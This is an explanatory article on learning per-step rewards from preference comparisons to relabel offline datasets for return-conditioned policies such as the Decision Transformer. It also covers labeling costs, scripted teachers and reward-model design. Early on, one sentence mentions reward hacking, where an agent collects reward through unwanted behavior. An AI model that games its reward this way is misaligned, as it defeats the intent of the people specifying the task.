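# Relabeling offline trajectories with rewards learned from preference comparisons, for return-conditioned sequence models

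## What relabeling with learned rewards means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, called an offline dataset, without further practice. Most offline methods need a reward for every recorded step, but many datasets have none. Relabeling with learned rewards supplies them. People or AI models compare short clips from the recordings, and a neural network trained on their judgments estimates a reward for each step. These estimates are then added to the dataset.

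Suppose a laboratory has a few hundred recordings of people trying to put a drink can into a bin with a remote-controlled robot arm. The recordings contain positions and motor commands, but nothing that marks one moment as better than another. Writing a reward function by hand means turning a loosely stated goal into an exact formula, which takes expert effort. A poor formula invites reward hacking, where the agent collects reward through behavior nobody wanted (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The formula may also need measurements that the recordings lack. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lists thermal cameras, accelerometers and motion trackers among the equipment that a precise reward can require.

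But almost anyone can watch two three-second clips of the arm and pick the better one, for example when the gripper holds the can in one clip and closes on air in the other. Kim and colleagues collected such comparisons for the same can task. Their instructions were to favor the clip in which the arm catches the object, and to settle near-ties by how far the object moved.

The procedure has five steps:

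1. Collect comparisons. Draw pairs of segments (a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and a trajectory is one recorded episode from start to end) and have a labeler mark which is better, or that they are equal. In many experiments the labeler is a scripted teacher, a program that knows the true reward and picks the segment with the larger sum.
2. Fit a reward model, a network that outputs a number for each step, so that the segments labelers preferred get the higher sums.
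3. Test the reward model before anything depends on it. Kim and colleagues plotted their model's output along episodes in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The reward rose as the robot neared the goal and fell when it flipped over.
4. Relabel. Run the reward model over every step of every trajectory, including all the footage no labeler ever watched, and store the outputs as the rewards.
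5. Train a policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) on the relabeled dataset, and run it.

Steps 1 to 4 look much the same for any kind of final policy. Research groups differ at step 5, where most have used policies that are not return-conditioned. Numerical results from one kind of policy don't necessarily apply to the other.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Call the two segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output at step $t$, given the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The probability that a labeler prefers $\sigma^1$ is then

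$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right)}$$

Each segment's weight is the exponential of its summed reward, and the probability that it is preferred is its share of the total weight. If the rewards along $\sigma^1$ are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2, and those along $\sigma^0$ sum to 1, the weights are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The probability of preferring $\sigma^1$ is then 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73.

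Fitting compares such probabilities with what labelers chose. In the convention of Kim and colleagues, the label $y$ is 1 when the labeler prefers $\sigma^1$, 0 when the labeler prefers $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\right]$$

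In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeler prefers $\sigma^1$ and about 1.31 if the labeler prefers $\sigma^0$. In the second case, training lowers the rewards along $\sigma^1$ and raises those along $\sigma^0$. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two terms, which is smallest when the two reward sums are equal.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 10 to the reward of every step changes no probability, as long as both segments have the same length. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, which is awkward for a policy that takes a requested total as its input. The rewards of single steps are also hard to determine. A sum of 2 can come from rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, or from a single reward of 2 at the last step, and one comparison fits both equally well. Narrowing this down takes many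 comparisons, with the good and bad moments distributed differently in each.

### Training and running a Decision Transformer

The best-known return-conditioned policy comes from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. It uses a transformer, the kind of network that language models use to predict the next word.

Preparing the data starts with computing the return-to-go at each step, which is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. If an episode has rewards 1, 0, 2 and 1, its returns-to-go are 4, 3, 3 and 1. The second and third are equal because the second step earns no reward.

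Each trajectory then becomes a sequence that cycles through return-to-go, state and action. The network receives a window of the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ entries, and learns to predict each recorded action from everything before it in the window. The only training loss is mean squared error for continuous actions such as motor commands, or cross-entropy for discrete ones such as button presses. The network learns which actions went with which returns-to-go in the recordings, but it never estimates how good an action is.

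To run the policy, the user gives the network a target return and the starting state. The network outputs an action, the agent takes it, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target before the next step. If the target is 4 and the rewards are 1, 0, 2 and 1, the network receives targets of 4, 3, 3 and 1, the same numbers as in training. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task they plotted. On some Atari games, including Seaquest, the agent beat the best recorded episode when given a target above that episode's return.

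In relabeled data, the rewards come from a model rather than the environment, so when the policy runs there is no reward to subtract from the target return. The reward model could be run alongside the policy to supply one, but Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, decided against this because of the extra computation and because reward models generalize poorly to unfamiliar states. Instead, they lower the target by a fixed amount per step so that it reaches zero when the episode ends.

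Behavior cloning, which *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) defines as mimicking the recorded policy by supervised learning, copies good and bad episodes alike. Chen and colleagues compared it with the Decision Transformer, which conditions on return, and with cloning only the best tenth of the data by episode return. Over eight simulated control datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, cloning the best tenth 56.7, and cloning everything 39.5, on a scale where 100 is an expert. So with plentiful data, the return-conditioned policy behaves much like an imitator of the best episodes, and the reward mainly needs to sort episodes correctly. The two methods differ more when data is scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the available recordings, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and cloning the best tenth scored 28.5. All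 of these figures come from true rewards, not learned ones.

### Temporal-difference methods and stitching

Temporal-difference methods instead learn a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward to expect after taking that action. They learn it by bootstrapping, which moves the estimate for one step toward the recorded reward plus the current estimate for the next step. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) are recurring examples in this literature. The policy then favors the actions with the highest estimates. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this exploits errors in the estimates, which would explain why such methods need built-in pessimism and the Decision Transformer does not. The two families also differ in how much the timing of rewards matters. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of each episode, CQL's score fell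 from 111.0 to 9.0 on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, while the Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. This tolerance may not extend to learned rewards, even though comparisons determine sums of rewards better than single-step rewards, because the experiment kept the true totals intact and a learned reward can get the totals wrong.

In exchange, temporal-difference methods can do stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories into a path that no single trajectory contains. Tu and colleagues illustrate it with six states and four recordings, which run 1→3→5, 1→4→6, 2→4→5 and 2→4→6. A temporal-difference method can find the unrecorded path 1→4→5 because its value for state 4 draws on every recording that passes through state 4, including those that began at state 2, and the value of moving from 1 to 4 depends on that value. A Decision Transformer that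 starts in state 1 with a high target in effect uses only what followed state 1 in the recordings. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) calls the general condition "trajectory coverage", which requires the dataset to contain high-return trajectories that begin at the initial state.

(The limit is not absolute. Chen and colleagues trained on random walks over a small graph and got shortest paths out, by having the model generate the largest plausible return afresh at each node.)

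With true rewards, weak stitching only hurts the policy. With learned rewards, it can also protect the policy from the reward model's errors, which is the argument Tu and colleagues build on. In their example, 1→3→5 is the best path from state 1, but the reward model gives the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 when its true reward is 2. The temporal-difference policy therefore stitches together 1→4→5, while the return-conditioned policy stays with 1→3→5, the best path in the data. Tu and colleagues constructed this case by hand, and the opposite case is just as easy to construct. If 1→4→5 really were the best path, the return-conditioned policy would earn less reward by not stitching. A toy example can't show which case is more common in practice, because that depends on how often reward models overrate a step that makes stitching look worthwhile.

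### The test tasks and the normalized score

Most of the experiments use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets from simulated tasks. Its locomotion tasks have three simplified bodies (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) that must run forward. For the hopper and the walker, the hand-coded reward combines forward speed, a penalty on large motor commands and a bonus for staying upright. Each body comes with several datasets, and the names matter when reading results:

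| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| medium | 1 million steps from a half-trained policy with about a third of an expert's score |
| medium-replay | everything an agent recorded on its way to that medium level |
| medium-expert | 1 million medium steps plus 1 million expert steps |

A medium-expert dataset contains many excellent complete episodes, which suits an imitator. Medium-replay is a jumble of mostly poor ones.

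AntMaze, also from D4RL, puts the four-legged robot in a maze and gives a reward only when it gets within a set distance of the goal. Useful parts of a route are spread across many episodes, so stitching matters more here than in locomotion. Adroit is a set of D4RL tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, such as turning a pen or opening a door. Robosuite provides the robot arm that lifts a cube or moves the can, with recordings from either one proficient operator or six operators of varying skill. Robosuite results are usually success rates.

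For the D4RL tasks, researchers report a normalized score:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

If a random policy earns a return of 100 on a task and an expert earns 3,100, a policy that earns 1,600 gets a normalized score of 50. Scores can slightly exceed 100, and often do on medium-expert data.

The raw score in this formula is the benchmark's hand-coded reward, even when the policy learned from human preferences. Kim and colleagues told labelers to mark down a hopper that landed unsteadily, even if it had traveled farther, and then scored the resulting policies with the hand-coded reward, in which forward speed is a main term. They justify this by saying that the labelers, who were the researchers themselves, were experts in the field. Even so, a policy can score lower for behaving as the labelers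 preferred.

### Where the procedure came from

Researchers were learning rewards from comparisons before deep learning reached the field, but Kim and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with showing that the approach could solve complex control tasks with deep neural networks. Those agents kept practicing while people compared their behavior. According to *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), Shin and Brown (2021) were the first to try the offline version. They combined an existing method for learning rewards from preferences with an off-the-shelf offline algorithm. The Decision Transformer appeared the same year, for datasets that already had rewards.

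Kim and colleagues then changed the reward model. In their Preference Transformer, the transformer is the reward model, not the policy. It is non-Markovian, so the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps as well as the current one, and it gives some steps more weight than others when it predicts a preference. All the offline policies they trained on its rewards used IQL, a temporal-difference method, so their results are not direct evidence about return-conditioned policies.

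Training a return-conditioned sequence model on rewards learned from preference comparisons seems to have first appeared in print as a baseline. Kang and colleagues were proposing a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without assigning a reward to each step. One of their baselines was a Decision Transformer trained on rewards from a Bradley-Terry model, with a scripted teacher labeling the comparisons. Its normalized scores over nine locomotion datasets summed to 683.0, less than 5% below the 714.5 that the same architecture reached with the true reward. Each dataset had three training runs, and the target returns came from the original Decision Transformer experiments, where the true rewards had set their scale.

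Tu and colleagues wrote 19 months later, in December 2024, that nobody had investigated conditional sequence modeling for offline learning from preferences. Given the baseline, that claim is slightly too strong, but theirs does seem to be the first study to focus on the combination. Even their policy is a hybrid. They train a Decision Transformer together with a temporal-difference value function, and at run time the policy generates actions for five target returns and carries out the one with the highest estimated value.

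## Collecting the comparisons: who labels, how many, and at what cost

Human judgment enters the procedure only through the comparisons, and each choice between two clips gives about one bit of information. The reward model must use a few hundred or a few thousand of these choices to assign a reward to every step in a dataset that may hold two million. How well it does this depends on what labelers see, what they look for, how many pairs they judge and who they are.

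### What the labeler sees

A longer clip shows more context, such as whether a stumbling robot recovers, but it takes longer to watch and its one label covers more steps. If the clip is too short, the labeler may be unable to tell a jump from a fall. Kim and colleagues used 100 steps, or 3 seconds of video, for every task. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of which pairs are worth labeling, used 50. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) released human labels for 30 tasks in *Uni-RLHF*, covering more than 15 million steps. They collected 2,000 pairs for each of five Atari games. If the other tasks had as many, the average clip was about 125 steps long.

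The simplest way to choose pairs is at random, as Kim and colleagues did. Yuan and colleagues note that this often works about as well as more sophisticated methods. But it wastes labels when most of the data is poor, because many pairs then show two robots failing in similar ways. Random pairs also mix behavior with circumstance, because an ant robot beside the goal looks better than one far away, however each got there. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this problem for a simulated off-road robot by pairing only clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. That is easy in a simulator, but an existing dataset may contain few such pairs.

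Labelers also need instructions on what counts as better. Kim and colleagues gave them an aim, then faults that override it, then a tie-breaker. For AntMaze, the aim is to reach the goal as soon as possible without wandering or falling. An ant that has fallen over, hovers or heads away from the goal should lose even if it is closer to it. For the two-legged walker, the faults include slipping and walking on one leg. If the clips are still nearly tied, the robot that moved farther wins. Writing these instructions takes some of the same expertise as writing a reward function, but the writer can use phrases like "walks abnormally" without turning them into a formula.

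In some pairs, neither clip is better. Kim and colleagues let the labeler choose a neutral option, which counts as a tie. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used an AI model as the labeler and discarded every pair for which it gave no preference. This keeps out doubtful labels but loses the information that the two clips are about equally good. Removing the neutral option would be worse, because labelers would have to guess on near-identical clips and their guesses would look like real preferences.

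### How many comparisons

Kim and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset, with more for larger mazes and for more mixed data. The last column below is their reported time divided by the number of comparisons.

| Datasets | Comparisons | Reported time | Seconds per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium maze | 100 | up to 10 minutes | up to 6 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 1,000 | 1 to 2 hours | 3.6 to 7.2 |
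| Locomotion, medium-replay | 500 | up to 10 minutes | up to 1.2 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 100 | 1 to 2 hours | 36 to 72 |
| Robosuite, one operator | 100 | up to 10 minutes | up to 6 |
| Robosuite, six operators | 500 | up to 10 minutes | up to 1.2 |

Some of these times can't be right, because nobody can watch two 3-second clips in 1.2 seconds. The original footnote may have swapped the two locomotion times. Switching them back would give plausible rates of about 6 seconds for one and 7 to 14 seconds for the other, but it wouldn't explain the six-operator Robosuite figure. The rate for the large mazes is the most useful for planning.

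A hundred pairs of 100-step clips cover at most 20,000 steps, or 1% of a medium-expert dataset, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Even 2,000 pairs would cover at most 20%. Tu and colleagues warn that rewards are often wrong when a small set of comparisons is used to label a large dataset.

Collecting more comparisons brought only a modest gain in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Cutting the standard 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered performance by about 10%, averaged over four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. However, the labels came from a scripted teacher, and the method learns a great deal from the unlabeled recordings first and never fits a reward model. The small drop may be due more to that earlier learning than to the labels.

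Theory suggests that more labels are needed. Yang, Hu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far an idealized version of their method falls short of the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the part of the bound that comes from limited preferences is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

Neither group trained a return-conditioned policy. Such a policy might need fewer comparisons because it depends mostly on how whole episodes rank, but this is a guess. An easy test would be to train a Decision Transformer on rewards learned from 200, 500 and 2,000 of the same comparisons.

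Some comparisons should also be kept out of training to test the reward model. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 and held out 10%. With only 35 held-out pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one.

### Experts and crowd workers

Kim and colleagues did all their own labeling. They argue that control tasks need better feedback than language tasks do, that training outside labelers takes substantial effort, and that crowdsourced labels can be noisy. But because they also designed the reward model, their labels may be more consistent than those an ordinary user would get.

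Yuan and colleagues instead paid about 100 workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, none with experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. Each worker received a task description, the standards for judging, and five example labels that the researchers had explained in detail. The researchers also mixed in a small set of pairs that experts had already labeled, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. During collection, they reviewed incoming labels and rewrote the task description where workers had misread it.

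To measure the effect, they had experts label 300 clips of a simulated car turning left through traffic. Crowd workers then labeled clips from the same task with the description alone, with the examples added, and with the filter added as well. Their agreement with the experts rose at each stage, reaching 98%.

This is the best published evidence here that untrained people can label comparisons well, but it covers only one driving task. A collision or a missed turn is easier to see than the difference between a steady and an unsteady landing. Some of the increase in agreement from filtering is also automatic, because the filter removes labels that disagree with experts. Agreement with experts is the right target only if the experts want what the eventual users want.

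Crowd workers and experts tend to make different errors. Crowd workers misread the criteria or click carelessly, and the filter catches much of this. An expert working alone makes fewer slips, but any quirk in that person's taste affects every label. Checking the expert's labels against each other won't reveal the quirk, but having a second person relabel a small share of the pairs would.

### Why scripted teachers mislead

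A scripted teacher labels comparisons using a known reward. It costs nothing per label and makes no mistakes, so it is useful for experiments that need thousands of labels under many conditions. But anyone who can build one for their own dataset already has a reward and doesn't need relabeling. Its value is in research, where it serves as a substitute for human labelers, though a poor one.

The program adds up only the reward inside the clip. Suppose one simulated walker lurches forward and earns 3 per step for 100 steps, but is toppling over as the clip ends. Another walks steadily and earns 2.5 per step. The sums are 300 and 250, so the program picks the lurching walker. A person sees that the lurching walker is about to fall and picks the steady one. The sum leaves out the reward lost to the fall because that loss comes after the clip ends.

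Kim and colleagues found real cases of this kind. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted teacher picked the ant closer to the goal even though it had flipped onto its back, while the human labeler picked the other ant. In a walker pair, the scripted label again took no account of a fall. Kim and colleagues also plotted how often human and scripted labels agreed on each task. They give no figures in the text, but describe disagreement as "quite high across all tasks".

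Whether the labels come from a script or from people can change which reward model looks best. On Kim and colleagues' locomotion tasks with scripted labels, IQL policies scored an average of 79.6 with a simple Markovian reward model and 80.1 with Preference Transformer. With human labels, the averages were 62.4 and 83.7. A researcher who tested only with scripted labels would have concluded that the choice of reward model hardly mattered.

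Yuan and colleagues compared crowd labels with scripted ones, again only with temporal-difference policies. The two performed nearly equally well on locomotion with IQL, but on the left-turn driving task, policies trained from crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, against 52% for scripted labels. They attribute such gaps to the scripted teacher being shortsighted, which fits the falls and flips, though they didn't test the explanation directly.

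Researchers often try to make scripted labels more lifelike by flipping some at random. Yang, Hsu and colleagues flipped up to 20%, and their method's performance declined only gradually. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which proposes another way to infer rewards from preferences, goes up to 40%. But random flips are a mild kind of error. Take the earlier pair with reward sums of 2 and 1, where the Bradley-Terry model gives the better clip a 0.73 chance of winning. If 20% of labels flip, that chance becomes

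$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx 0.64$$

A reward model fits 0.64 with a gap of only 0.57 between the two sums, instead of 1. With enough data, the better clip still gets the higher sum, but the rewards shrink in scale, which affects what counts as a high target return later.

People mostly disagree with a scripted teacher in systematic ways, not at random. If people consistently penalize falls and the script consistently ignores them, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. So a method that tolerates having 20% of its labels flipped at random may still fail when the labels are wrong about one kind of behavior.

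### AI models as labelers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also compare clips. In Wang and colleagues' method, the user describes the goal in one sentence, such as minimizing the distance between a cube and a hole. The model receives two images and first describes how well each one achieves the goal. It then receives a second prompt containing that description and labels the first image as better, the second as better, or the two as not discernibly different. Skipping the written analysis lowered success on three of the four tasks where they tried it. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 for each image, instead of a comparison, did worse on all seven tasks.

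They checked the labels against each task's true reward. Labels were more accurate when the two images differed more in progress toward the goal, as one would expect of people, and correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task. Policies trained from these labels matched or beat policies trained from true-reward labels on six of seven tasks. These experiments used online learning, where the agent keeps practicing and labels on its new behavior can correct the reward model. An offline reward model can't be corrected this way.

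Wang and colleagues also made the arm transparent in the simulated robot-arm tasks so that the model could focus on the object, an aid that a real dataset might lack. Google's Gemini-Pro did poorly on folding cloth, so they switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task. Usage quotas kept them from running GPT-4V on the rest. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the accuracy reported by Wang and colleagues is probably out of date.

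A more basic limit is that the AI labeler works from single images. A still frame can show how far a drawer is open, but not whether a robot is speeding up, wandering or about to land badly, which Kim and colleagues told their labelers to watch for. An AI labeler for locomotion would need video or a series of frames.

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to fixed datasets, so it is the closest to the relabeling procedure. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also uses AI preferences, but trains the policy on them directly, without a reward model.

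*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives two reasons why AI labels go wrong. Labels become ambiguous when several aspects of a task compete, for instance when the gripper is closer to the object in one image but the object is closer to its destination in the other. A single fixed camera can also hide information needed for a correct label. To see how much accuracy matters, the experimenters replaced the AI model with a program whose labels were right a set fraction of the time. Higher accuracy led to faster learning, and below 50% the learned signal steered the agent away from the goal. The agent could still learn when every label was wrong, because it also received the true reward and could keep exploring. A policy trained only on a relabeled dataset has neither the true reward nor further exploration to make up for bad labels.

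These accuracy tests compare AI labels with a true reward rather than with people's judgments, so they miss whatever the scripted teacher misses. If a vision-language model marked down a flipped robot that was close to the goal, as a person would, the test would count that label as an error. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem in a task where a robot sweeps a cube into a hole. Policies trained from AI labels beat those trained from true-reward labels, and they suspect this is because the hand-coded reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require. A few hundred human labels on the same pairs would show whether a given AI labeler is good enough, and would cost little.

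### Getting by with fewer labels

One way to save labels is to choose pairs whose answers will teach the most. OPRL (Shin and colleagues, 2023) trains several reward models and asks about pairs on which they disagree. Yang, Hu and colleagues object that this can spend labels on parts of the data that no good policy would visit. Their method, OPRIDE, trains a value function for each reward model and picks the pair of trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximizes

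$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose $V_i$ gives the trajectories 8 and 4 while $V_j$ gives them 3 and 6. The expression equals 7, and the two functions rank the trajectories in opposite orders, so the label will count against one of them. If $V_i$ gives 8 and 7 while $V_j$ gives 3 and 2, the expression is zero. The functions differ on how good both trajectories are but agree on which is better, and asking would teach nothing.

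Yang, Hu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which pairs to label, with only ten comparisons per task. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the average score was 58.1 with random pairs, 56.8 with pairs chosen by disagreement and 83.5 with pairs chosen by OPRIDE. They kept the rest of the method unchanged and trained the policies with IQL.

On some tasks, the good results reported with ten labels owe little to the labels. Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained policies on data in which every reward was zero. On a pushing task, these policies scored 57.5, against 59.1 with OPRIDE, so the labels contributed almost nothing. On a sweeping task, they scored 29.0, against 78.5 with OPRIDE, so the labels clearly mattered. Any claim about label efficiency needs this kind of baseline, because a cautious offline method can do well just by staying close to good recordings.

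Active choice also has practical drawbacks. OPRIDE updates its reward models and value functions after every answer, so a labeler has to wait between questions, and a hundred crowd workers can't work in parallel unless the method is changed. A plain Decision Transformer has no value functions, though someone training one could fit them just to choose the pairs.

Labelers can also build ranked lists, which yield more preference pairs per comparison. In LiRE (Choi and colleagues, 2024), they place clips in order through a sequence of comparisons, and the finished list implies a preference for every pair in it. If they insert each new clip by binary search, ranking 10 clips takes at most 25 comparisons and yields 45 pairs, while ranking 100 takes at most 573 and yields 4,950. The extra pairs are not independent evidence, and one wrong answer can misplace a clip relative to many others.

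Ranked lists also have to be planned before the comparisons are collected. Yang, Hsu and colleagues ran LiRE on existing human comparisons for a simulated hand that turns a pen. LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4 on two datasets, while their own method scored 70.2 and 89.0. They attribute LiRE's low scores to its need for clips that recur across comparisons. On a button-pressing dataset from the LiRE project, the two methods scored about the same.

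A third option is to let a model extend a few human labels to many more pairs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a handful of labeled comparisons and generates the rest. Excluding ties, the generated labels agreed with a scripted teacher's on 90.3% to 98.8% of pairs in six of seven tasks, and on 67.0% in the seventh, the same kind of sweeping task that Wang and colleagues used. Some of that gap could come from the hand-coded reward, if its reward for grasping makes the scripted labels a poor standard. A user without a true reward could not tell that the labels for one task were unreliable unless they set aside some human labels as a check.

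Nayak and colleagues instead collect a little more information per comparison. Their labelers also tick reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness, and the reward model learns to predict these reasons along with the preference. When two clips differ in several ways, a reason shows which difference mattered to the labeler. Ticking a box takes a second or two, much less than watching another pair. They trained the policy in a simulator on the task's own reward plus the learned one, so their results don't show how much reasons would help without the task's own reward.

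Labels can also be reused across tasks. Kim and colleagues list meta-learning among the known ways to reduce the feedback needed. The reward model first learns from related tasks, then adapts to the new one with fewer comparisons. This suits a laboratory with many similar robot-arm tasks, but it helps little with a first dataset, when there are no earlier labels to reuse.

### A budget for 2,000 comparisons

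Published studies report label counts far more often than prices, so the figures below rest on assumptions that a reader should replace with their own:

- Clips have 100 steps and last 3 seconds. A person watches one after the other and takes 4 seconds to choose, for 10 seconds per comparison.
- Expert time costs $60 an hour and crowd time $15, including platform fees.
- Every option needs one hour of expert time to write instructions or a prompt. The crowd needs two more, for worked examples and check pairs.
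- One crowd question in ten is a check with a known answer, and the filter discards 15% of the remaining labels.
- An AI labeler costs 1 cent per pair of images, returns no preference on a quarter of pairs, and needs 200 expert labels to measure its accuracy.

| Labeler | Pairs shown | Expert hours | Crowd hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2,000 | 6.6 | 0 | $393 |
| Crowd workers | 2,614 | 3.0 | 7.3 | $289 |
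| AI model | 2,667 | 1.6 | 0 | $120 |

On these assumptions, a crowd is cheaper than an expert only above about 1,100 comparisons, because it costs more to set up. Kim and colleagues used 100 to 500 comparisons on most datasets. An expert can label that many in under an hour and a half, and a crowd isn't worth organizing. At 10,000 comparisons, the expert would cost about $1,730 and the crowd about $720.

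Most of the AI option's cost is expert time spent writing the prompt and checking the labels. Dropping the check would save $33, but the quality of the labels would then be unknown. Sending eight frames per clip would give the model some evidence of motion, but if price scales with the number of images, it would raise the query cost from $27 to about $213 and the total to about $307.

Having three crowd workers judge every pair and taking the majority label raises the total to about $507. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority label is right about 90% of the time. Longer clips also raise the cost. With 200-step clips at the same playback speed, each comparison takes 16 seconds, and the expert's bill rises from $393 to $593.

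## Turning comparisons into a reward for each step

A label on a pair of 100-step clips records a single judgment, but relabeling needs a reward for all 200 steps. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame. Suppose a hopping robot stumbles at step 40, recovers, and still travels farther than the robot in the other clip. The labeler prefers the clip with the stumble, and the label doesn't show that step 40 was a mistake.

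The Bradley-Terry model starts by spreading the credit evenly. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward at step $t$ of segment $\sigma^1$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)} = P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] - y$$

and every step of $\sigma^0$ has the same slope with the opposite sign. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$. If the labeler prefers $\sigma^1$, so that $y = 1$, and the model gave that choice a probability of 0.73, the slope is −0.27 at every step. Training then raises all 100 rewards along $\sigma^1$ with equal force, including the reward for the stumble.

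Stumbles can still end up with low rewards, because one network produces the rewards for every clip and gives similar steps similar values. Suppose stumbles occur in 20 of 100 preferred clips and 60 of 100 rejected ones. Training raises the reward for stumbling 20 times and lowers it 60 times, so the reward falls overall. This doesn't work when two behaviors always occur together. If the robot faces left in every clip with a stumble, the labels can't show whether people disliked the stumble or the direction.

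### A network that scores one step at a time

The simplest reward model is Markovian: it takes one state and one action and outputs the reward for that step. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network whose layers multiply their inputs by adjustable weights and pass the results through a simple function. With two hidden layers, the formula is

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 [s_t, a_t] + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

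Here $[s_t, a_t]$ is the state and action joined into one list, the $W$s and $b$s are adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Kim and colleagues used 256 units in each hidden layer. The simulated hopper's state has 11 numbers and its action has 3, so the network has about 70,000 adjustable numbers, which may have to be fitted to only 100 labels.

A Markovian model always gives the same state and action the same reward, as temporal-difference methods assume. But it can't take the past into account. If the state contains only positions and speeds, a robot arm that lifts a can on the first attempt gets the same reward for the lift as one that has already dropped it three times. A person who watched both clips would probably rate them differently.

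### Reasons for letting rewards depend on the past

The most direct reason to base a step's reward on earlier steps is that the current state may leave out something the task depends on. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated hopper to do a double backflip, and a single state doesn't show how many rotations the robot has completed since takeoff. The hopper learned the trick with rewards that Preference Transformer had learned from 300 human comparisons, while an agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn it. This experiment was online, so the reward model labeled steps the agent collected as it practiced rather than a fixed dataset.

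A second reason is how people watch. A labeler views a clip from beginning to end, so an early event can affect the rating of a later one. People are also highly sensitive to remarkable moments, a finding Kim and colleagues take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people playing Atari games took longer to react and moved their eyes more when a large reward or penalty was possible. This sensitivity is a reason to give steps unequal weight, but a Markovian reward could have unequal weights too.

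The backflip is a strong case for using history because the state doesn't include the rotation count. Ordinary running is a weaker case because the hopper's state already includes its joint velocities, so a single step contains much of the evidence that the robot is about to fall. History may still help there by letting the model produce a better-shaped reward, meaning one that guides the agent more smoothly toward the goal. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why Preference Transformer also did well with labels from a scripted teacher, which adds up a Markovian reward.

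### Adding a memory

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Joseph Early and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to predict a trajectory's total reward. An LSTM processes a clip one step at a time, updating a memory at each step. "Multiple instance learning" refers to problems where a label covers a group of items and the learner must work out the value of each item. Kim and colleagues kept the architecture but trained it on preferences.

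In outline, the model computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat r_t = g(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the memory after step $t$ and $g$ converts it into a reward. The preference probability is the usual one, with the sum of $\hat r_t$ as each segment's score. Two identical states can now get different rewards if different events came before them.

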